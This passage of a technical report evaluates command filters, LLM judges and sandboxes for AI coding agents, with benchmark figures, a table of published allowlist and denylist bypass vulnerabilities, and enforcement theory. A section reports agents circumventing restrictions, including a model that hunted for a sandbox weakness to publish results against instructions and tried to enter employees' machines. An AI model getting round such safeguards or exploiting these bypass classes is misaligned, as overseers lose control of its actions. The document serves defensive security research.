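Liu and colleagues tested which scores mattered by switching them off one at a time in the version without the judge. Detection fell from 75.91 percent to 42.27 percent without the score for meaning, 52.73 percent without paths, and 60.91 percent without patterns. Without parsing and structure, it fell only to 73.18 percent, a loss of six commands. Structure probably mattered little because most dangerous commands in the set also name a risky program or path.

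### Unfamiliar commands and sandboxed runs

The researchers then tried three other collections of dangerous commands, each paired with an equal number of safe ones. One contains GTFOBins entries for programs that weren't used in writing CARE's rules. Another contains 50 commands, each disguised in five ways. The third comes from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attack code. The approximate detection rates below are calculated from the combined score the paper gives for these tests. False positive rates are in brackets.

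| Collection | Regular expressions | General LLM judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins (69) | 35% (0%) | 88% (23%) | 59% (13%) |
| Disguised commands (250) | 39% (0.4%) | 98% (25%) | 89% (12%) |
| Exploit-DB (123) | 70% (1.6%) | 72% (22%) | 54% (8%) |

On Exploit-DB, the 22 regular expressions detected more dangerous commands than CARE, a much more elaborate filter, and blocked fewer safe ones, although they missed 83 percent of another collection. Liu and colleagues explain that published attack code tends to repeat the same destructive phrases, which suits keyword matching.

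CARE's false positive rate rose from 0.91 percent to between 8 and 13 percent, partly because the researchers chose about three in ten of the safe commands for containing words that look dangerous.

In a test closer to real use, a language model wrote 600 commands for a set of attack tasks, and the commands were run in a sandbox. Any command that passed the filter and ran successfully was counted as harmful. This measure is loose, since a command can run without damaging anything, but it allows comparison. With no filter, the rate was 74.83 percent. Full CARE reduced it to 52.50 percent, and CARE without its judge reduced it further, to 37.33 percent.

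The judge made CARE worse here, although it had seemed to help slightly on the main test. It released 92 commands that the scores alone would have blocked, and 91 of those ran successfully. The researchers suggest that one reason is that the same language model wrote and judged the attacks.

### AgentTrust and the effect of tuning

AgentTrust, discussed earlier, applies 170 rules and 42 further risk patterns and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Yang first tested it on 300 proposed actions, including shell commands, file operations and network requests. Its verdict matched Yang's own label in 95.0 percent of cases.

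Yang then wrote a second set of 630 actions to check whether the rules had been fitted too closely to the first. When AgentTrust missed an action, Yang added a rule and kept the action in the test. The published scores, 96.7 percent overall and about 93 percent on the obfuscated commands, therefore describe the patched rules. Yang says this isn't a test on unseen data, but doesn't give the score before patching. Another comparison in the paper gives 95.4 percent on the same set, perhaps because it leaves out four rules for made-up web addresses that appear in the tests.

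Writing rules for the commands a filter misses on a benchmark raises its score faster than it improves the filter. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of writing dangerous commands, a filter catches 600 of them, and a benchmark contains 100 chosen at random. The filter should score about 60 percent. If it misses 40 commands and its author writes a rule for each, the score rises to 100 percent. If each rule catches only the command that prompted it, the filter now catches 640 of the 1,000. Rules that generalize would catch more, but the benchmark can no longer measure whether they do.

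An early version of AgentTrust with 22 rules scored 44.3 percent on the 300 actions. The next version, with 68 rules and broader patterns, scored 94.0 percent. A later release nearly doubled the rules from 86 to 170, but the score fell slightly, from 97.7 to 97.0 percent. The 84 added rules may well help in practice, but the test couldn't measure that because the score was already near the maximum.

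A fairer method is to test a filter on commands that the people who write its rules have not seen. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on 1,313 commands that were not in the main test, and kept variants of the same template out of that test. The two sets still came from the same sources, which may have helped CARE on the main test.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared some successful attacks on Claude Code's LLM judge with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic improved the judge, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence of general improvement. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but that figure is less informative because it also includes the attacks Anthropic had seen.

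Yang concedes that AgentTrust's rules "cannot, even in principle, reason about runtime data flow", and no amount of tuning changes that. This limit is why the rules misjudged the upload command described earlier. Yang expects a full shell parser to raise the score on obfuscated commands from about 93 toward 99 percent, but a parser wouldn't reveal what data a command uploads.

### How accurate LLM judges are

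An LLM judge can consider meaning that a pattern misses, but its measured accuracy varies widely from test to test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports what the judges in three products decided during 128 routine operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The last three rows show the results.

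| Judge and test | Dangerous or unauthorized actions let through | Harmless or authorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General judge, Liu and colleagues | 33% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Yang's 300 actions | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Claude Code's judge, Anthropic's March test | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | 80% | 31% |

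DeepSeek-V3, a general open model, missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust's rules on the same set (2.3 against 5.4 percent). Its overall accuracy was lower, at 82.3 percent against AgentTrust's 95.0, but only about 13 of its 53 errors were missed dangers or flagged harmless actions. Most of the errors concerned the middle verdicts, such as whether an action deserved a warning, so overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a filter. When DeepSeek-V3 checked everything the rules hadn't blocked, the misses fell to 0.8 percent and the false positives rose from 2.3 to 9.0 percent.

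The far worse figures of 54 to 93 percent measure something different. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a judge that hadn't been told the rule couldn't enforce it. In one task, the user asks for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's.

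Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions. The share of unauthorized actions let through fell to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 to 26 percent for Codex and 20 percent for Qwen Code. Each judge also blocked fewer authorized actions, at most 3 percent of them. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

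Stronger models helped much less. Codex's judge let through 77 of 84 unauthorized actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses dropped from 10 of 24 to 1 with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give a verdict in every closer review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks in a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

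Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own judge. In most of the misses the company examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting its history on a shared server. The judge did better when there was little doubt about permission, missing only 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them obfuscated.

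### When dangerous commands are rare

About 40 percent of the commands in CARE's main test were dangerous. An agent doing ordinary work will propose far fewer, so a larger share of the alarms will be false, as happened with Cisco's detector of disguised commands. If *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

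*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, so 100,000 commands include 100 dangerous ones. The rates from the main test then give:

| Filter | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| CARE | 76 | 24 | 909 |
| General LLM judge | 67 | 33 | 11,239 |
| Granite Guardian | 82 | 18 | 45,854 |

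In the main test, 167 of CARE's 170 alarms were correct. If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, nearly half of its alarms would be correct. If dangerous commands were even rarer, that share could fall to about 1 in 13.

The 909 false alarms are a rough estimate, because the rate comes from three wrongly blocked commands out of 329. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.6 percent, or 300 to 2,600 false alarms. At CARE's rates on unfamiliar commands, there would be 8,000 to 13,000 false alarms. The rate of zero for regular expressions is also uncertain, since a filter that wrongly blocks 1 safe command in 200 would have a fair chance of blocking none out of 329.

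The effect of a false alarm depends on whether a person or an agent handles it. If every alarm went to a person, CARE would produce 985 prompts, 909 of them false alarms, and users already approve almost everything. An agent that receives a refusal can usually try another way. In a test with up to five turns per task, agents completed 65.33 percent of harmless tasks both with CARE and with no filter. With Granite Guardian, which refused 529 commands, they completed 49.33 percent.

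### Average miss rates and chosen commands

The calculation above assumes that dangerous commands resemble those in the test. An opponent who chooses the command can make that assumption false.

In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the filters of eight coding agents on 4,174 commands that break a read-only policy when run. Li passed the commands to the products' unmodified filters and also ran each command in an isolated container to label it by its actual effect. The table shows the share of commands that three of the filters allowed, and the last row combines the other five.

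| Type of command | Number | Codex | Gemini CLI | Mistral Vibe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From published vulnerability reports | 33 | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 3% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 2% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Automatically varied commands | 2,685 | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Permitted programs with side effects | 55 | 71% | 75% | 36% |
| Changes to the project's own files | 28 | 54% | 54% | 25% |
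| All commands | 4,174 | 5% | 7% | 4% |

The combined rates are low mainly because almost two thirds of the commands are automatic variations, which these filters handle well. If the fifth row had 2,685 commands and the fourth had 55, Codex's combined rate would be close to 50 percent with the same filter. CARE's 75.91 percent also combines different rates, since CARE detected 92.1 percent of commands aimed at passwords and keys but 62.5 percent of those that reach outside the project folder.

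Write *m*(*c*) = 1 if the filter lets the dangerous command *c* through and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark measures the average

Σ *P*(*c*) × *m*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the share of the benchmark that consists of *c*. An opponent who knows of a single command with *m*(*c*) = 1 can use that command every time. The miss rate is then 100 percent, whatever the average was.

Li also ran trials close to this situation, in which two language models operated seven of the products with restrictive rules switched on and received commands chosen to exploit known gaps. The forbidden effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials. Of the ten trials where it did not, the filters blocked the command in two, and in most of the other eight the model declined to run it. The trials show what a prepared opponent could achieve, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks.

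A test can also overstate how well a defense works if the attacks were developed against a different system. An outside company tested Claude Code with its judge switched on against 72 planted instructions, ten times each, and none succeeded. But the company had refined the attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't part of the test. Even without the judge, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against the newer Claude models, so the result provides little evidence about how much the judge helped.

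Li's own filter, ShellPlan, allowed none of the 4,174 commands. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* random trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, or about 0.07 percent here. That limit applies only to commands drawn the same way as the sample, and an attacker has no reason to choose commands that way.

ShellPlan accepts only forms of command that Li has explicitly described, and sends the rest for review. Li compared it with an LLM judge in tests where ten language models worked as agents and nobody was available to approve anything:

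| Protection | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 87 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 |

Most of the lost tasks involved smaller models, which often failed to find another way after a refusal. The six strongest models completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks with ShellPlan.

False positives also depend on which commands are tested. ShellPlan accepted all 160 read-only commands in Li's set of everyday development work. But ShellPlan accepted none of 108 read-only steps from recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, because the agent began every command by changing to the project folder, which ShellPlan didn't support.

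## Vulnerability reports and incidents in deployed agents

Li's trials measured what a prepared opponent could do in a laboratory. In deployed products, security researchers usually find gaps one at a time and report each to the vendor. The vendor fixes the gap and publishes an advisory, and the gap gets a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalog run by the American organization MITRE.

Advisories often come well after the fix. Mistral released a corrected version of its coding agent Vibe on September 12, 2026, and the advisory followed a month later (Cornelißen, *Coding-Agenten*, 2026). GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) states that Claude Code users with automatic updates already have the fix. The delay protects users who update promptly but leaves others unknowingly exposed.

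### Eight gaps in four products

The dates in the table are those of publication.

| Date | Product | What the check assumed | Type of gap | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cursor, denylist | a forbidden action appears in a listed form | equivalent wording | denylist removed in 1.3 |
| August 2025 | Cursor, allowlist (CVE-2025-54131) | an allowed command contains no other command | nested command | fix in 1.3 |
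| November 2025 | Claude Code, read-only check (CVE-2025-64755) | the check understands one utility's own instructions | parsing error | fix by automatic update |
| November 2025 | Cursor, allowlist (CVE-2025-62354) | the words in the text are the words the shell runs | missed expansion | 2.0 and later not affected |
| December 2025 | Claude Code, read-only check (CVE-2025-66032) | the check divides a line as the shell does | parsing error | fix in 1.0.93 |
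| January 2026 | Cursor, allowlist (CVE-2026-22708) | an approved command does the same thing whatever ran before it | changed state | fix in 2.3 |
| October 2026 | Mistral Vibe (CVE-2026-109429) | the parser finds every command the shell will run | text that becomes code at run time | fix in 2.25.4 |
| October 2026 | Roo Code (CVE-2026-110202) | simplifying a command keeps its meaning | faulty canonicalization | none, project discontinued |

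Half of these cases concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. On July 21, 2025, Backslash Security published *The Denylist Delusion*, about Cursor's denylist, the list of commands that its agent was not supposed to run by itself. The company had found at least four ways around the list, according to Information Security Buzz, and Cursor acknowledged the problem. Cursor then removed the denylist. The changelog for version 1.3 lists the removal as a security improvement, "in favor of allowlists".

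The same version also closed a gap in the allowlist, described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025). HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) described another in November, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) described a third in January. The author of an allowlist doesn't have to foresee every dangerous wording, but whether the filter uses an allowlist or a denylist, it has to work out which commands a line contains before it can look them up, and it can get that wrong. By June 2026, Cursor's documentation described allowlists as best-effort guardrails and not hard security boundaries, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

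Both Claude Code gaps were in the check that lets read-only commands run without user approval. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) describes a gap that let a command write to any file. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes one that let a command run any code, though exploiting it reliably required prompt injection.

A filter with a low average miss rate can still have a severe vulnerability. Mistral Vibe's filter allowed about 4 percent of forbidden commands, the smallest share among the three filters shown separately in Li's results, but the gap described in its advisory received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

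Vibe and the editor extension Roo Code were two of five products with advisories between October 13 and 16. In two of the others, JetBrains' Junie CLI and Z.ai's ZCode, opening someone else's project could start helper programs named in the project's settings. Cornelißen notes that there was no approval step to bypass. A better pattern list would not have helped either product. In June 2026, the command filters of ten out of eleven open-source agents failed tests by the security firm Adversa AI, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

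### Which gaps a patch can close

Some of these gaps are coding mistakes that a patch removes for good. Others come back in new forms because the filter reads only the command's text and the fact it needs lies elsewhere, so a patch can fix only one instance at a time. It is reasonable to count a gap as a coding mistake if parsing the command correctly would have been enough for the filter to block it or ask for approval.

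Roo Code's gap is a coding mistake. The extension simplified each command before comparing it with the allowlist, and the simplified text could name a different program from the one the shell would start. Correct canonicalization would fix this, and would probably be easy to add. However, every version has the gap, and the developers archived the project in May 2026. People can still install the extension, and the gap will stay open on their machines.

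The two Cursor gaps from August and November 2025 also pass the test. The nested command and the expansion were both in the text, so a correct parser would have detected them, as would a parser that requested approval for any line it couldn't fully parse.

In Cursor's vulnerability of January 2026, by contrast, the approved command could be entirely ordinary. An earlier command had changed environment variables, the named settings that programs inherit from the shell, and this changed what the approved command did. The researcher danusminimus, who found the vulnerability, writes in *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)* that the attack worked even when the allowlist was empty. In one form of the attack, the user is asked to approve a command that seems safe. A person who sees only the command's text can judge it no better than the filter can, as with `cat notes.txt`.

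This classification is debatable. Cursor had let certain shell built-ins run without approval even though they weren't on the allowlist. The text of those commands showed that they changed settings, so a filter that considered the whole session would have had enough information to detect the change. On this view, Cursor made a mistake and corrected it in version 2.3. But a start-up file or a project's configuration can change the same settings without any command passing through the filter. The patch blocked one way of changing those settings, but what an approved command does still depends on them.

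Mistral Vibe's parser found a harmless, permitted command, but the shell also ran text that the parser had taken for data. Mistral can refuse the construct that made this possible, and users of the new version are safe from it. The general problem remains, because text can turn into code at run time and no list of the constructs that allow this is known to be complete. AgentTrust's decoder failed on nested encodings for the same reason.

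The Claude Code gap of November 2025 was a fixable bug in how the check read the instructions for one utility. But many utilities have small languages of their own, and a filter has to interpret each one correctly to approve its commands safely. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains why auditors keep finding such gaps in lists of approved commands. Blocking all arguments would make the commands useless. Blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing every option of every command, so although each error can be fixed, nobody knows how many are left.

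Even denylist gaps, which look like the clearest recurring type, vary in how practical they are to patch. Going by Chen and Lin's counts, a patch is realistic for commands that change a file's permissions but nearly hopeless for commands that read a file.

The three allowlist gaps found in Cursor within six months had different causes, and each fix may have worked, so they do not prove that such gaps always return. Researchers also tend to look harder at a popular product once somebody has found something in it, which may partly explain the series. Still, the three gaps show that fixing a known one gave Cursor's users little reason to assume that the filter was now correct.

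### Agents that took another route

No attacker took part in any of the following cases. An agent wanted to finish its task, met a restriction, and found another way.

OpenAI's model for long-running tasks, the one that described its way around a scanner, also publicly posted results that it was supposed to keep internal. OpenAI had given it a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those. When its sandbox blocked the upload, it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

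The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to use GitHub, but not why it tried to get around the sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The case also shows that text filters are not the only restrictions with gaps, since a sandbox enforced this one.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because steps that look acceptable individually may add up to something nobody would approve. When it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to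 other employees. The comparison is rough because a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behavior. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude reached data that was behind an access token or a fee, got past limits on its web-fetching tool, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company says the cases had minimal impact and rates them as much less serious than the security incidents it reported in July and September. None of the restrictions was a denylist for shell commands, but the cases are relevant because Claude treated a restriction on one route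 as if it left the others open.

Better models may not solve this. Anthropic writes in an engineering article that its more capable models make fewer errors but also find more inventive ways to reach a goal, and often get past limits that "nobody thought to write down". OpenAI had reached a similar view of the coding agents its staff use. Its report, quoted in *How we monitor internal coding agents*, describes the models as "overly eager to work around restrictions" when pursuing a user's goal. IT Brief UK adds that they were more likely to do this when the wording of the request nudged them towards it.

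*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a less dramatic incident that is probably closer to what most users will encounter. Laura Bell Main was working on a training course, with the code in one project and the course material in another. Claude Code blocked the agent from editing files in a folder that one of her rules covered. The agent said it would make the change another way, and did. She told it that she had fixed the permissions and that it should carry on. When the rule later blocked the agent again, it worked around the rule more than once before it stopped, told her what it had done, and wrote that it should have asked first.

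The rule was wrong because Bell Main had written it relative to the current folder, and both projects had a folder with the same name. When the session moved from one project to the other, the rule started blocking the folder where the work had to happen and stopped protecting the one she meant, so she wanted the edits the agent made. A rule meant to protect a password file had the same fault, and nobody had noticed. The state of the machine can therefore change what a rule covers as well as what a command does.

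This makes the episode hard to judge. An agent that stopped at every mistaken rule would be safer but more annoying, and Bell Main admits that her first reaction was to loosen the rule without understanding it. She concluded that the agent had read the rule literally, as a ban on one tool, when she had meant to protect the files. In a later review, another AI agent found that her additional guard scripts let some actions through when the scripts failed, and that nothing prevented the original agent from editing its own rules.

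A denylist can miss a command that nobody meant to disguise, if there is more than one ordinary way to write the command and the list covers only one. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a July 2025 post on Cursor's forum, a user describes putting a program on the denylist because the agent kept starting a server with it. The agent started the server anyway, and the user thought it had "somehow found a way to bypass" the list. The command was in a form that developers use every day, so the agent probably wasn't trying to avoid anything.

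### Counting what nobody reports

Case reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Researchers publish the command that got through a filter, not the thousands it correctly stopped, and a company has no reason to announce that its agent accepted a refusal. This makes filters and agents look worse than they are. But commands that get through unnoticed are never reported, so there could also be more failures than the published number.

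The number of advisories is a poor basis for comparing products, because a product with none may have an excellent filter or may never have been examined. Severity scores don't help either, because they measure how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how many users are exposed. HiddenLayer scored its Cursor finding 9.8 out of 10, but the flaw affected only people who let commands run automatically under an allowlist.

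Official records show little sign that attackers used these gaps. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, noted that a demonstration existed for the Claude Code gap of December 2025, and recorded no exploitation of the Cursor gap of January 2026. However, it made the Claude Code entry within an hour of the record's publication, when attackers had hardly had time to use the gap.

Alert counts have similar problems. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, according to IT Brief UK. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system, so the figure is not a count of real workarounds. The monitor still seems to have been useful, since it flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others they hadn't.

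Estimating how often incidents occur requires reviewing sessions chosen without regard to whether anything went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closest to this. The researchers used a language model to check 8,600 real sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and some from their own work, for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. A second model challenged every severe finding. Severe cases turned up in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions.

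That figure covers much more than command filters. It includes agents that merged code without authorization or claimed an approval they never received, but excludes milder cases. It is a rate per session, and one session can contain hundreds of commands. The researchers warn against using these data to compare models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

The most useful figure for a command filter would be how often an agent still causes the forbidden effect after a refusal. Vendors could estimate this from their own logs where the logs record the later command and someone checks what it did. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives that figure in these reports.

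## What checks on text can guarantee, and what must be enforced at run time

Most of the filters that failed in earlier sections let unfamiliar text through, or permitted programs whose behavior nobody could predict from the command. A filter that avoids both mistakes can be sound, even if it is simple.

### A small language with a guarantee

Take a policy that forbids changing or deleting an existing file. This grammar describes every line the filter permits, and the filter blocks all others:

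```
command = "pwd"
        | "wc -l " name
        | "mkdir " name
name    = 1 to 20 letters from a to z, then optionally ".txt"
```

Three steps show that the filter is sound:

1. A permitted line contains only lowercase letters, spaces, full stops and the hyphen in `-l`. None of these makes the shell expand anything, redirect output or start another command, so the words reach the program as written.
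2. The first word names one of three programs. A name always begins with a letter, so the program can't mistake it for an option.
3. `pwd` prints the current folder, `wc -l` counts the lines in a file, and `mkdir` creates a new folder or fails if the name already exists. None of them changes an existing file.

This covers all of the more than 10^28 lines that fit the grammar. The halting problem is not an obstacle, because the language has no loops and none of the three programs runs code that it receives. The grammar also has no nesting, so a regular expression can recognize it. Deny patterns fail because they describe only some of the forbidden lines, not because regular expressions are too weak. The expression for this grammar describes every permitted line from its first character to its last.

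Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) state in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that a check that must finish before the program starts can enforce exactly the decidable policies. If a policy is undecidable, the check can only enforce a stricter, decidable one. For example, it can't admit exactly the programs that eventually stop, but it can admit those that stop within 100 steps. The grammar is a stricter policy of this kind.

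The designer could also permit chains such as `mkdir reports && pwd`. Each command is safe in whatever state the previous one left, so the chain is safe too. This reasoning fails when a policy restricts combinations of commands. For example, if a policy forbids sending anything over the network after the agent has read a private file, reading and sending can each be safe alone but not in that order. A filter that checks each command separately would have to ban one of them entirely.

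The guarantee depends on assumptions about the machine. `wc` and `mkdir` must run the standard programs, not an alias, a function or another program earlier in `PATH`. A harness can ensure this by starting a clean shell with a fixed `PATH`, or by skipping the shell and passing the program's full path and arguments directly to the operating system. The installed versions must behave as documented. No other program, such as a development server, may respond to the new folder by changing a file.

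The guarantee also holds only for this policy. If the policy instead forbade reading anything outside the project, the same grammar would be unsound, because `notes.txt` could be a symbolic link to a file elsewhere, which `wc -l` would open.

The filter blocks much harmless work. It rejects `mkdir "reports"` and `mkdir ./reports`, though an agent can easily rewrite those. It can't allow test runners or build tools, since they run whatever code the project contains. Agents using Li's ShellPlan, a much larger filter of this type, also completed fewer harmless tasks than agents without a filter. A designer can reduce this loss by allowing more forms of command, but must repeat the three-step argument for each one.

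### Claude Code's matching rules

Claude Code accepts far more than this grammar allows. According to Anthropic's documentation, it still follows one principle of a sound filter: when it is unclear whether a rule applies, it usually makes allow rules harder to match and deny rules easier to match.

| Situation | Allow rules | Deny rules |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands in one line | every command must match a rule or be read-only | one match is enough, even inside a loop or a command substitution |
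| A variable set in front of the command | match only if the variable is on a list of safe ones | match whatever the variable is |
| A file tool uses a path that goes through a symbolic link | the path and the file it leads to must both match | one of the two is enough |

Before matching, Claude Code splits a line at operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|`. It also removes a fixed set of wrappers, programs that only run another command in a particular way. A rule for `npm test` therefore also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds. For some other programs that start commands, such as `watch`, a general allow rule has no effect, and the user still has to approve each command.

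If a line ends in an unfinished `&&`, Claude Code treats it as unparseable and doesn't split it, so an allow rule for `npm` commands doesn't approve `npm test &&`.

Claude Code's built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls`, `wc` and `grep`, comes closest to a sound allowlist. Claude Code checks several of the assumptions listed above before it lets these commands run. It allows a wildcard in `wc -l src/*.py` because every option of `wc` only reads. It prompts for a wildcard with `sort`, because `sort` has an option that writes a file and a filename could look like that option. It also prompts when a command changes `PATH`, and when a command changes to another folder and then runs `git`, because that folder may contain scripts that `git` runs automatically. If a command redirects its output, Claude Code checks the target against the rules for editing files.

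Such a list takes much more work to get right than a four-line grammar, and researchers found two gaps in this check in 2025.

Anthropic claims much less for deny rules. A deny rule for a program doesn't match every way of starting it, so the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a file applies to Claude's own file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, such as `cat`, but not to scripts that open the file themselves. The documentation refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the command's text.

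It also recommends against patterns that restrict a command's arguments, such as one that permits downloads from a single website, because the same address can be written in many forms or stored in a variable. Users can instead deny the download programs and give the agent a separate tool for fetching web pages, with a rule that names the permitted domain. The filter then compares one clearly defined field instead of interpreting a command line. Shell commands may still reach the network in other ways, so Anthropic suggests combining this approach with the sandbox.

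### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex compares rules with a list of arguments instead of a line of text. OpenAI describes this as the same kind of list that the operating system receives when a program starts. Codex splits a shell script only if it is a plain chain of commands. These chains form a small grammar like the one above, although it can contain any program.

Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Rules Engine* that Codex treats any other script as a single call to the shell, so a rule that allows one of the programs inside it doesn't apply. A rule that forbids one of those programs doesn't match either, whereas Claude Code looks for forbidden commands inside loops and substitutions. Codex therefore relies more on what happens to commands that match no rule. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs by default in a sandbox that usually limits it to the current workspace,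 with network access turned off. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

### Checks on what programs request

A program must make a system call to create a folder, open a file or contact another computer. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The command `mkdir reports` and the inline Python that creates the same folder are written differently, but both make the same kind of system call. A check on system calls therefore doesn't depend on how the command is written, and Linux has only a few hundred system calls.

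File permissions are the oldest check of this kind. Each file has a record of which users may read, change or run it, and the kernel checks this record when a program opens the file. File permissions give little protection against an agent that runs under its user's account, because the agent has the same rights as the user. They are much more useful when the agent runs under a separate account with fewer rights.

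A sandbox adds limits for one command or session. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, shell commands can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. A connection to a new domain needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the LLM judge. Anthropic notes that the limits also apply to every program a command starts, so a permitted utility can't escape them by starting another program.

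Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A text check makes a harmful command less likely to run, and a sandbox limits the damage if one does.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a run-time monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks the rules. Write σ for a run, meaning the sequence of steps a program takes, and *P*(σ) for "this run obeys the policy". The policy has to meet three conditions:

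- *P* judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the beginning τ of a run breaks the policy, nothing that follows can repair it: ¬*P*(τ) ⇒ ¬*P*(τσ) for every continuation σ.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps: if ¬*P*(σ), then some finite beginning of σ already breaks the policy.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Rules about who may access which file qualify, because the violation happens at the moment of access. A requirement that every job eventually finish is not a safety property, because a job still running may finish later. Secrecy fails the first condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have printed in another run with a different secret.

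Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. A monitor for this policy needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In "file read" it has no rule for sending, so it stops the program at any attempt to send. The monitor can enforce this across any number of commands, which a filter that checks each command separately can't do.

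This policy also prevents some leaks, but only by being stricter than secrecy requires. For example, it would stop a program that reads a recipe and then asks for the weather forecast. The policy works only if the monitor recognizes every way of reading and sending. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". Anyone writing a denylist has the same kind of problem, but with far more possibilities to cover.

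Hamlen and colleagues compared monitors with checks that finish before a program starts. A monitor can enforce every policy that such a check can, since it can run the same check as soon as the program loads. It can also enforce policies that no advance check can enforce exactly, such as a ban on writing to a certain part of the disk. For example, no known analysis can determine whether the script that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever run `mkdir reports`, but a monitor can let the loop run and refuse the request for the folder if it comes.

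They also found that some policies meet Schneider's conditions even though a monitor can't enforce them in time. Suppose a program announces that it no longer needs a resource, and the system gives the resource to another program. The policy requires such announcements to be true. A monitor can detect a false one only when the first program uses the resource again, and by then both programs have access to it.

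If a check refuses a command in advance, nothing has changed yet. If a monitor stops a script after it has renamed 60 of 100 files, someone has to finish or undo the renaming. This is a reason to keep a text filter even when a sandbox would eventually block the forbidden step.

Some secrecy policies become enforceable if the system changes what a program receives. Hamlen and colleagues describe a policy that requires a program to behave as if a secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this by stopping the program, because it would have to compare the run with one in which the file is absent. A tool that rewrites the program before it runs can enforce the policy by removing the file from every folder listing the program requests.

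A sandbox can achieve much the same by hiding the file from the command. In a post also called *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison quotes Anthropic's point that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never entered. This holds whether an attacker, the user or the model tries to extract them.

### Practical pitfalls

Schneider's result assumes that every relevant step goes through the monitor, that the program can't tamper with it, and that it can stop the program. These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), describes mistakes made while building Janus, a tool that checks the system calls of an untrusted program:

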